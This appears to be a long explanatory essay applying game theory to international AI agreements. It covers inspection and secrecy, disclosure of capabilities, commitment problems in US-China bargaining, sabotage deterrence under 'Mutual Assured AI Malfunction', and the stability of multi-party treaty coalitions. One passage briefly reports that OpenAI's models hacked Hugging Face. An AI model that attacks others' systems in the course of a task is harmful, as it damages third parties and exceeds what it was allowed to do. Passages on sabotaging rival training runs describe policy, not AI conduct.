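Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, τ is the chance of detecting an attempt, δ is the discount factor and k is the cost of trying. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, and G is what the state would gain by arming successfully, both measured relative to its payoff after the agreement collapses. With δ = 0.95, S = 4, G = 10 and k = 0.2, inspectors need an 11 per cent chance of detecting an attempt if λ is 0.1, but 57 per cent if λ is 0.3. Technology that a state can develop quickly therefore requires closer inspection.

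Inspections can prevent the two states from agreeing because inspectors see more than whether a state is complying. If they saw only that, the states could always agree, however strong the temptation to cheat, by inspecting more closely. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count.

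Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off also shaped most Cold War arms negotiations, and that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races and doesn't show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. A government that doesn't want limits can also use spying as an excuse to reject them.

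The trade-off between verification and secrecy is worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, easily mistaken for civilian work and located near other secrets. Large AI data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can train a frontier model, serve customers or do military work. An inspector who looks closely enough to tell these uses apart might also learn how the model works. Limits on the number of chips should therefore be easier to verify than limits on what the chips compute. Coe and Vaynman similarly compare producing nuclear material with turning it into weapons.

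Several proposals are meant to reduce what inspectors learn by accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that fewer secrets are nearby. It also suggests that AI systems might one day review confidential information and report only whether a developer had followed the rules. Both sides would then have to trust the AI inspector.

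*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes simpler methods, such as cameras in data centres, records of who has held each chip, and checks for hidden rooms during construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency already makes such construction checks at nuclear sites. Most of these methods reveal where hardware is rather than what developers have discovered. According to the paper, whistleblowers and custody records could work even if a state split its development among many small sites.

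Other proposals would reveal more. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. Either country could use the locations to choose targets, and the capability reports could intensify the race if they showed that it was close.

Better detection also has to arrive in time. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a country that broke out of it could not gain a decisive lead too quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what would happen after either caught a violation.

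### Choosing what to disclose, and to whom

These models support different rules for different kinds of information. Publishing capabilities helps when the gap between rivals is wide or luck matters a lot, but is dangerous when rivals are close and a small lead decides the race. News that a developer has stopped helps if it arrives quickly enough that someone is willing to stop first. Modestly faster news can do harm if the firms were relying on an agreement to stop together. Inspection works best when it covers something a state can show without exposing its other secrets.

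A laboratory that warns of a danger can reveal its capability without meaning to. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can reduce the risk, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is advanced and speed up to catch it. In the numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60 per cent likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they warn less often. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories and 28 per cent of the others with such evidence publish a warning.

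This selection lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to exactly 60 per cent, at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. A larger reward would produce more warnings, but the rival would also speed up after a larger share of them. With a confidential channel to defenders as well, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

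### Results that depend on the modeller's choice of beliefs

In models of hidden information, players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule gives no answer after an event that has zero probability in the equilibrium. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual solution concept for these games, the modeller can often choose what players believe after such an event, and that choice may determine the result.

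In Ding's numerical example, a laboratory with no outside reward gains 0.75 from warning, before the cost of preparing the report. If its rival speeds up, the laboratory loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't. If the rival would take any warning as proof that the laboratory was advanced, and would certainly speed up in response, no laboratory would warn. The rival would then never see anything that contradicts its belief, so silence is an equilibrium.

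Game theorists use refinements to rule out implausible beliefs of this kind. The Intuitive Criterion excludes any type that could not gain from the surprising action under any response. Here it excludes neither type, because both could gain if the rival ignored the warning. A stricter test, D1, attributes the action to the type that would gain under the wider range of responses. A less advanced laboratory can gain from warning if the chance that the rival speeds up is below 75 per cent, an advanced one only if it is below 25 per cent. The rival should therefore conclude that the laboratory is less advanced and keep to its planned pace, so silence is no longer an equilibrium. In the equilibrium that remains, laboratories do warn, and the rival speeds up after about 11 per cent of warnings.

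A modeller can check for this problem by listing every action that nobody takes in the equilibrium and trying every belief the others could hold if somebody took it. If the result holds only under some of those beliefs, the modeller should say so and report the other equilibria. The D1 refinement isn't enough on its own, because it assumes that rivals reason in a particular way, and real companies may not. The safest results need no refinement. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, a firm that has passed the upper bound and learns that its rival has stopped will stop too, whatever it believes about when the rival stopped.

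The initial beliefs need a similar check. In the opening example, racing is the only outcome when 70 per cent of sides are worried, but pacing becomes possible at 76 per cent. Few analysts could estimate a rival government's intentions that precisely, so a modeller should report the 75 per cent threshold as well as the prediction.

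## Bargaining between rivals who cannot bind themselves

Even rivals who know each other's strength and intentions perfectly can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to conflict. No court can hold the United States or China to a promise, so each government has to consider what its rival will want to do in a few years, when that rival may be much stronger.

### What each side will accept

A bargain is a division that both sides prefer to their outside options, meaning what each would get if it refused. Suppose A and B are rivals over something worth 100 in each period, such as the profits and influence that come from leading in AI. If they can't agree, they fight a contest, such as an all-out race, a trade war or sabotage. A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 15 by fighting. Over a single period, A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from the contest and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. A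 therefore accepts any share of 45 or more, and B accepts any division that leaves A with 75 or less. The range acceptable to both, from 45 to 75 for A, is 30 wide, which equals the total they would lose by fighting.

The Nash bargaining solution, from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), is the division in this range that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. Here that product is (x − 45)(75 − x), which is largest when A's share x is 60. If the contest reduced A's payoff by only 5 and B's by 25, the range would run from 55 to 85 and A would get 70. The side that would suffer less from a conflict gets more, even though no conflict takes place.

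Ariel Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the process of haggling. The sides take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. If each side values a gain in the next round at 90 per cent of the same gain now, the side that makes the first offer gets 53 per cent of whatever they are dividing. If the other side is less patient and values it at only 80 per cent, the first side gets 71 per cent. When the sides are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, the result approaches Nash's solution.

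Modellers often get wrong what counts as disagreement. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes what the sides get during talks from what they get if one walks out. If both get nothing during talks, equally patient sides split the prize of 100 about evenly. A's threat to walk out doesn't change this, because A would get only 45 from the contest and gets about 50 from the deal. In AI, the race continues during talks, so a government that thinks it is winning loses little by stalling.

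### Why rivals fail to agree

A contest always wastes something, so both sides would always prefer some division of the stakes to fighting over them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) gives three reasons why rational states might fight anyway.

The first is private information, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A's chance of winning could be 80 per cent instead of 60, and only A knows which. A strong A, with the 80 per cent chance, would refuse anything below 65. B could offer 65 to be safe, or offer 45 and risk a contest. B does better with the lower offer as long as it thinks A is less than 40 per cent likely to be strong. As with good intentions, A can't prove its strength just by announcing it.

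Fearon's second reason is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to fighting, but at least one would later want to break it. The third is that the sides may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon gave this less weight because states can usually compensate each other with something else.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that indivisible prizes are a case of the commitment problem. If only one state can lead in AI, the two could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance for A and 40 for B. Both would prefer this to a contest with the same odds, because it avoids the losses from fighting. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 25 from fighting, so it would not accept the result. Powell also argues that most commitment problems have a common cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that is about to become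 much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

### A worked example of shifting power

Now suppose A's chance of winning a contest will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next period and stay there. A contest at any time settles who gets the 100 in every remaining period, and each side bears its cost of 15 only once. There are n periods after today, and neither side discounts the future.

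If B fights today, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning all n + 1 periods, so it expects 40(n + 1) − 15 = 40n + 25.

If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 today. From next period on, A could expect 90n − 15 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves B at most 100n − (90n − 15) = 10n + 15 from those later periods. B can therefore get at most 100 + (10n + 15) = 115 + 10n by waiting.

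Fighting today is better for B when 40n + 25 is greater than 115 + 10n, which means when n is greater than 3.

| Further periods | B fights today | B waits, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 105 | 135 |
| 3 | 145 | 145 |
| 4 | 185 | 155 |
| 10 | 425 | 215 |

This is the most favourable case for peace, because it assumes A will later give B everything the two save by not fighting. If A keeps that saving, three further periods are enough to make B prefer to fight.

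B fights here even though both sides have full information and would gain from a deal. With four more periods to come, A and B are dividing a total of 500. If they fight now, A gets 285 and B gets 185 on average, and 30 is wasted. Both would do better if A took 300 and B took 200, but A would not keep to that division after growing stronger.

### Why AI may produce this problem

AI could shift power unusually fast if a leader's systems speed up its AI research and turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Wagman notes that Amodei cited AI's acceleration of AI research in his September call to pace development.

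The speed of the shift also matters. If A's chance rises to 0.9 in three equal steps, one per period, a peaceful deal is possible with up to eight further periods, instead of three when it rises in a single jump, because A can compensate B at each step. But even a small jump can lead to a fight if the stakes last long enough. With 20 further periods, B prefers to fight if A's chance is about to jump by more than 4.5 percentage points.

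Patience makes fighting more likely here, whereas it helped the players to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the example has no last period, B fights when it values the next period at more than about 74 per cent of this one, because a patient B cares more about all the years in which it would be weak.

A shared risk of disaster can remove the commitment problem. Suppose the contest is an all-out race that, in every period, has a 20 per cent chance of destroying everything for both sides. B then prefers the race only if there are at least 25 further periods. If the chance is above about 23 per cent, B never prefers the race, however long the stakes last. The danger also weakens A's later bargaining position, because any race A threatened to start would endanger A too. This holds only if both sides believe in the danger and fighting increases it, but sabotage that stopped a reckless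 project might reduce it.

### Ways to make a promise credible

With four further periods, B needs 185 in total to give up the contest. A can hand over 100 today, so B would need another 85 later, but once A is stronger it would leave B at most 55. A remedy has to close this gap of 30.

**Benefit sharing.** A promise to share future income does nothing by itself, because A can stop paying once it is strong. A has to transfer something now that it can't take back later, or share capability as well as money. If B's access to advanced systems kept A's chance of winning from rising above 0.8, A could credibly leave B up to 95, more than the 85 B needs. Leaders will find sharing capability much harder to accept than sharing profits, since it means giving up part of their lead.

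**Staged agreements.** Dividing an agreement into small steps limits what either side can gain by cheating at any one step. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei, at the UN Security Council in September, proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Ways for governments to verify each other's commitments would come next, and then a global alert system. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does unaided, that would oblige developers to slow or pause specified work. In the worked example, such a slowdown would help by spreading A's rise over more periods. But the leader will usually reach the warning signs first, so it would have to slow down while its rival caught up.

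A can offer a **hostage**, something it values that is placed within B's reach and lost if A breaks the deal. In the example, A keeps its word if the hostage is worth at least 30 to it. Trade can serve as a hostage because each country's companies depend on the other's customers and suppliers, but both countries are reducing this dependence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States wanted to "de-risk" its ties with China without cutting them, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

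A third party could guarantee the agreement by promising to reduce A's payoff by 30 if A broke it. Barbara Walter (1997) argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that civil wars rarely end in a negotiated peace unless an outside power guarantees the fighters' safety while they disarm. No state is powerful enough to guarantee an agreement between the United States and China in this way.

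Threats can also close the gap. Salib's proposal to throttle trade if China refuses a pacing deal would raise B's cost of refusing. In the example, an extra cost of 30 is enough to make B accept. But B gets less than it could have won by fighting today without the threat, and it has a strong reason to make itself less vulnerable before the next negotiation.

### Sabotage as an outside option

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will not let a rival build overwhelming AI unopposed. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, others can sabotage it, from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual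 assured destruction, and believe it already describes the leading states' position. They want governments to stabilise it by clarifying the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and making projects more transparent.

MAIM relies on the same motive that leads B to fight in the worked example, but here A knows about the threat and can respond by holding back. If a successful bid would gain A 100, and a bid that B stopped would cost A 50 in wasted investment, A holds back only when the chance of being stopped is above two-thirds. If B notices 80 per cent of bids, its sabotage must work just over 83 per cent of the time.

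B must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose A's success would mean a loss of 100 for B. Sabotage that works 83 per cent of the time reduces B's expected loss by 83. But if it also carries a 10 per cent risk of setting off a war in which B would lose 1,000, it adds an expected loss of 100. B would then do better not to sabotage, and A, knowing this, would not believe the threat.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) question the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence of what its rival is about to achieve. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues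 that spies who count chips and data centres may miss an advance in algorithms, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance.

Even infrequent false alarms can undo deterrence. If B stops 70 per cent of real bids, A expects to lose 5 by making one. But if B also wrecks one in ten harmless projects, A expects to lose 5 by holding back as well, so the threat no longer deters it.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. The first point holds in the model, which requires only a two-thirds chance of stopping a bid, but it is unclear whether real sabotage could reach even that. An attack that only delayed a project by some months would have to be repeated, and the victim would learn from each attack how to hide and protect the next project. Sabotage is therefore more likely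 to improve the weaker side's terms in a negotiation than to replace an agreement.

### The talks between the United States and China

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two governments agreed, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the ChinaTechNews.com report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

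Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but its report included no specific commitment about military decisions. At the start of December, the two countries had no agreement to limit how fast either develops AI or how capable its models can be. Their leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

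The agreements the United States and China have reached so far were relatively easy because neither side gives up future power. The dispute over chips is harder. Roytburg reports that looser US chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Instead, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. This dispute is a commitment problem because chips are also a source of bargaining power. If the United States sold more of them in return for Chinese restraint, China could use them to become stronger and then ask for better terms. Chinese officials can likewise argue that a slowdown that leaves China behind would let the United States ask for better terms later. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the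 AI race* (2026) that Washington fears slowing down will let China catch up, while Beijing fears it will leave China further behind. They recommend cooperation on containing cyber incidents, which requires neither country to slow down.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear in September what kinds of incident would lead either side to use the incident channel, or what that side would then disclose. A government that reports an accident may reveal how advanced its AI is, like the laboratories in Ding's model, so each side has a reason to define "serious" narrowly.

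Trump's description of the race as having one winner and no second place treats leadership as indivisible. If Fearon is right that states can usually compensate each other, the two countries could share the benefits of leadership even if they can't share the position. But the follower would have to trust the leader to keep sharing them, which is Powell's point that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. Linking AI to trade gives the two countries more to exchange, but it also means that a quarrel about tariffs could disrupt the talks on AI. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

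Another obstacle to a deal matches none of Fearon's three reasons. Before the September summit, Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". With the United States ahead, he may believe that the race is worth more to his country than any available deal. Fearon's argument assumes that both sides see conflict as wasteful, and better verification would not persuade a government that disagrees. Waiting may suit Beijing too. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, interprets Xi's approach to the May summit as an attempt to gain time and prevent new export controls.

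### How a third party changes the bargain

A third party can change the terms without joining the talks. If another state would support B in a contest and reduce A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5, the range of acceptable shares for A in the one-period example falls from 45–75 to 35–65. The US restrictions on rented computing power have the opposite effect, because they prevent third countries from hosting Chinese developers and so leave China worse off without a deal.

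Outsiders can also make a deal impossible. A needs at least 45 and B at least 25, so they need 70 between them. If a third developer would take 35 of the 100 whenever the two held back, only 65 would be left, which is too little to keep both from fighting. A bilateral pacing agreement therefore has to cover other developers or ensure they can't catch up quickly.

Many other states fear that second course. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and in July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others. These countries also have some choice of supplier. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging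 Face, the company tried to use closed American models in its defence. Its chief executive said their safeguards blocked these attempts, so it used an open Chinese model instead. As long as both superpowers compete to supply these countries, neither can expect them to accept rules they had no part in writing.

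## Coalitions and treaties among many parties

When more than two states negotiate, some can sign an agreement while others stay out, unlike in a two-party negotiation. Each state therefore has to consider what the signatories would do if it did not join.

Game theorists study coalitions and treaties in two ways. In cooperative game theory, they assume that any group can make binding agreements and work out how its members could divide the gains. In non-cooperative theory, they assume that each party can join or leave as it likes and work out which groups would last. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same treaty.

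### What a group can secure for itself

In a cooperative game, a coalition is any set of parties, and its value is the total payoff its members can secure by working together. A division of the gains is in the core if every coalition receives at least its value, so no group would do better by breaking away.

Suppose three countries are considering a joint AI project worth 100. One makes chipmaking equipment and the other two can each host data centres. The project needs the equipment and at least one host. The only division in the core gives the equipment maker all 100, because if one host received anything, the equipment maker and the other host could drop it and share that amount. The core would be empty if any two of the three countries could run the project without the third, because each pair would have to receive at least 100, which would take 150 in total.

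The Shapley value, another way to divide the gains, gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. The equipment maker adds 100 unless it joins first, so it gets 67 and each host gets 17. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) finds the same contrast in a model of international agreements, where the core gives everything to the indispensable countries and the Shapley value spreads the gains. Kazakhstan, for example, accounts for 0.3 per cent of the value of the agreements but has a Shapley share of 3.7 per cent.

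However, some parties may be able to get more by leaving a Shapley division. In the joint project, the equipment maker and one host together receive 83 but could get 100 without the other host. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) states that this can't happen if the game is convex, meaning that a party never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one, because the Shapley value is then in the core.

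All of this assumes that a coalition's value doesn't depend on what outsiders do. That is reasonable for a laboratory that sells its results, but wrong for restraint, which benefits members and outsiders alike. To model restraint, the modeller has to specify how everyone else would respond if a group broke away.

### Ten parties and a treaty on restraint

Suppose ten identical parties each choose how much restraint to provide. Each unit benefits every party by 1, and providing q units costs the provider q²/2 in total. Without an agreement, each party provides one unit, because beyond that the extra cost exceeds the extra benefit to itself. Each therefore gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

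Now let s of the parties sign a treaty and choose what is best for them jointly. Each member counts the benefit to all s members, so it provides s units. The payoffs are:

- Member: s²/2 + 10 − s
- Outsider: s² − s + 9.5

If all ten sign, each provides ten units of restraint and gets a net payoff of 50. A party that left would get 81.5. Total restraint would fall from 100 units to 82, reducing that party's benefit by 18, but the cost of its own restraint would fall from 50 to 0.5.

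A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Both tests assume that no other party joins or leaves. Here a member of a coalition of size s gains (s − 1)(s − 3)/2 by leaving, which is positive whenever s is greater than three.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
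| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

A coalition of three is only just stable on both tests, because its members are indifferent about leaving. It achieves 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. The total number of parties cancels out of the comparison, so the limit would still be three with 100 parties.

Scott Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that a treaty can attract many signatories mainly when it achieves little more than countries would do anyway. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Without extra incentives, stable coalitions typically have two or three members, and never more than four in the common case of quadratic costs and benefits.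 Differences between countries can produce larger coalitions, but mainly by adding members that contribute little.

Cooperative theory gives a more optimistic result for the same ten parties. In the γ-core, which Chander and Tulkens developed for environmental treaties, a group that breaks away expects everyone else to act alone. A party leaving alone then gets 9.5, and nine leaving together get 41.5 each, so an equal split of 50 each is in the core. If a party that leaves instead expects the other nine to stay together, each party must receive 81.5 to remain, which would take 815 when there is only 500 to divide. The two traditions therefore differ in what they assume the remaining parties do after somebody leaves.

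### Clauses, payments and penalties

A minimum participation clause makes the cooperative theorists' assumption part of the treaty. If the treaty lapses unless all ten parties take part, a party that leaves gets 9.5 instead of the 81.5 it would get if the others carried on, so nobody wants to leave. But once one party had left, the other nine would each get 41.5 by carrying on and only 9.5 by letting the treaty lapse. They would want to waive the clause, and a party that foresaw this would leave.

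A treaty can also keep its members by requiring less of them. Suppose members provide only 35 per cent of the restraint that would be best for them jointly. If all ten join, each provides 3.5 units and receives a payoff of 28.9, very slightly more than it would get by leaving. The ten get 289 in total, compared with 143 under an ambitious treaty that only three join. Finus and Maus argued for such treaties in *Modesty May Pay!* (2008).

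Payments between identical parties can't hold the full coalition together, because there isn't enough to give everyone 81.5. But if three founders of a small coalition could bind themselves never to leave, they would do best to pay two more parties to join. Each newcomer would need 21.5, which would leave each founder with 14.8 instead of 11.5. The newcomers would end up better off than the founders paying them, which the founders may find hard to defend at home.

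In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club of countries that adopt a common target carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his model, no coalition that cut emissions substantially was stable without penalties for non-members, but small tariffs could sustain a large coalition with deep cuts.

In the ten-party example, suppose each member imposes a penalty of 3.5 on each outsider. A party that left the full coalition would lose 31.5 in penalties, the same amount it would gain by leaving. A members-only benefit worth 31.5, such as access to a shared laboratory, would have the same effect.

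Penalties also hurt those who impose them, especially if outsiders retaliate. If each member loses 1 for every outsider it penalises, members of a club of four get 8 each, less than the 9.5 they would get with no club. Members of a club of five get 12.5 each. Five founders therefore have to start together. After that, each remaining party gains by joining, except the last, which is indifferent. A clause requiring five signatures before the club takes effect lets the founders coordinate. The threat to let the club lapse is credible because four members would rather have no club than run it alone.

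### Members who foresee later exits

The standard stability test assumes that a party deciding whether to leave ignores how the others will respond. A farsighted party considers where the coalition will end up. If one party left a coalition of eight, two more would follow, because coalitions of seven and six are unstable, leaving a coalition of five. The first party to leave would then have a payoff of 29.5, compared with 34 in the coalition of eight, so a farsighted party would stay.

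Under this reasoning, a coalition of eight can last, and it achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain. The full coalition still can't last, because it would shrink to eight and the two members who left would get 65.5 each. The exact sizes depend on what indifferent members do. If indifferent members of a coalition of three left, the largest stable coalition would have nine members instead of eight.

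Two papers from 2026 model step by step how parties join and leave agreements. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, August 2026) covers agreements that can nest inside one another, as when two blocs with linked carbon markets sign a wider agreement. The signatories of each new agreement share the surplus it creates. Ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement built on it, and in one version of the model a single member can end an agreement.

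Heitzig proves that an agreement covering all the parties lasts once they reach it, and that no other arrangement lasts forever. They are certain to reach such an agreement if there are only three of them, if they are impatient enough, or if each prefers every full agreement to every partial one. Otherwise they might form and dissolve partial agreements forever, though nobody has yet found a case where this happens under the paper's final definition of a worthwhile move. Patience makes full agreement harder to guarantee, because patient parties lose little by holding out for a better share. Heitzig adds that automated negotiators, which can respond within seconds, would also make it harder to guarantee.

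This result is much more hopeful than Barrett's, but it depends on what a dissatisfied member can do. In Heitzig's model, a party can end the agreement but can't withdraw while the others carry on, so in the ten-party example it would compare 50 with 9.5. Most treaties allow a single country to withdraw, and the paper doesn't analyse that case. It also assumes that the parties can make side payments of any size.

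One of Heitzig's examples shows that a partial agreement can leave its signatories worse off. Three parties provide a public good with diminishing returns. When two of them agree to provide more, the third cuts its contribution from 0.25 to 0.17. Total welfare rises, but the signatories' combined welfare falls slightly. The ten-party example understates this problem because its outsiders don't cut back.

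In October, Grabisch and colleagues modelled four countries that join or leave a pollution treaty one at a time. Pollution harms three of them but not the fourth. If there is no penalty for leaving, the process always ends with a coalition of two. If the penalty is at least 1.424, no country wants to leave the full coalition. That is how much the unharmed country would gain by leaving, since its payoff is 4.5 outside the coalition and 3.076 inside.

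An exit cost keeps members from leaving but gives outsiders no reason to join. Even with it, the countries in this example stop at a coalition of two 81 per cent of the time if each looks only one step ahead. They reach full membership only when the unharmed country joins first. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose that route, because it leaves the three harmed countries better off and the unharmed one no worse off.

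They also propose dividing the gains so that the unharmed country is paid 4.5 and each of the others gets 1.37 more than with no treaty. The countries in the model don't consider these payments when deciding whether to leave. If they did, an exit cost of about 0.4 would be enough to keep them in. Agreeing on compensation before the countries join could therefore replace most of the penalty.

### Formal models of AI agreements

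No published model appears to apply these stability tests to an AI treaty among many states. The closest formal work models either one player's decision to join or, as in Roussel and colleagues, two players. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers two states or blocs, and suggests that the most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning the race. That test can be applied to each party in turn, so it would work equally well with ten parties.

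*The AI regulator's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models one developer deciding whether to join a governance scheme. The benefit of membership grows with coverage, the share of frontier AI capacity that the scheme includes and can verify. With illustrative values of 0.8 for the benefit at full coverage, 0.2 for compliance costs and 0.09 for the expected loss from mistaken sanctions, the developer gains by joining once coverage exceeds 36 per cent.

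In that model, a developer that stays out gets zero however many others join, so free-riding can't occur. If outsiders also benefit from others' caution, so that staying out is worth 0.4 at full coverage and proportionally less below it, the threshold doubles to 72 per cent. If staying out is worth more than about 0.51 at full coverage, a developer never does better by joining. Whether an AI agreement grows by itself or stays small therefore depends on how much of its benefit outsiders receive.

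Some detailed treaty proposals have no formal model behind them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China, with a technical body and an executive council whose members pay the regular budget. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team proposed the agreement, expects the founders to pay most of the early cost of monitoring, which makes it cheaper for smaller countries to join later. Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters, while outsiders would face import bans on their AI services.

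Other proposals involve joint projects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans for shared laboratories, partly as an incentive for states to sign a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global project that could balance capability against safety research without competitive pressure, while everyone else remained restricted. The project would need coordination that is perhaps unprecedented, and if it succeeded, it might become powerful relative to any single member. In a coalition model, each member's payoff would then have to include the risk of losing control of the project.

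### What carries over from climate treaties

Barrett's limit of three matters less if only a few parties need to join. If the United States, China and perhaps one other party are the only ones able to build the most dangerous systems, a coalition of three includes all of them. But a long pause would give others time to catch up, so the number of parties that need to join depends on how long the agreement is supposed to last.

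*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which judges coordination on AI to be harder than past arms control, quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's observation that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. If he is right, the powers that matter most to an agreement resemble the unharmed country in Grabisch and colleagues' example, which the others had to pay to join.

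A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could deny outsiders the chips for frontier training. According to MIRI, US companies (chiefly Nvidia) design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips also wear out, so outsiders would gradually lose capacity. Climate policy has no close equivalent to this control over supply, because nobody can stop a country from burning its own coal.

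The earlier race, with a prize of 100 and a 15 per cent risk of disaster from a lone racer, shows how much export controls on chips could matter. If ten developers share the prize by pacing, each gets 10. A developer that leaves the agreement to race alone, and is certain to finish, expects 100 − 0.15L, where L is the loss from disaster. Pacing is then stable only if L is above 600. Suppose export controls cut the lone racer's chance of finishing to 25 per cent, and that it gets nothing if it fails. It then expects 25 − 0.0375L, and pacing is stable if L is above 400. If its chance is 10 per cent or lower, it gains nothing by leaving, whatever the value of L. Strong enough controls could therefore keep an agreement stable even among parties that don't fear disaster.

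This advantage may not last. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs, and China is trying to build its own supply chain. MIRI also worries that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, taking knowledge that export controls can't easily stop.

Superintelligence differs most from the ten-party example in how much harm a single defector can cause. In the example, nine cautious parties still provide most of the benefit when the tenth leaves, whereas one reckless superintelligence project might cancel the caution of all the others. A partial agreement would then be worth much less, but so would free-riding, because the defector would be exposed to the disaster too.

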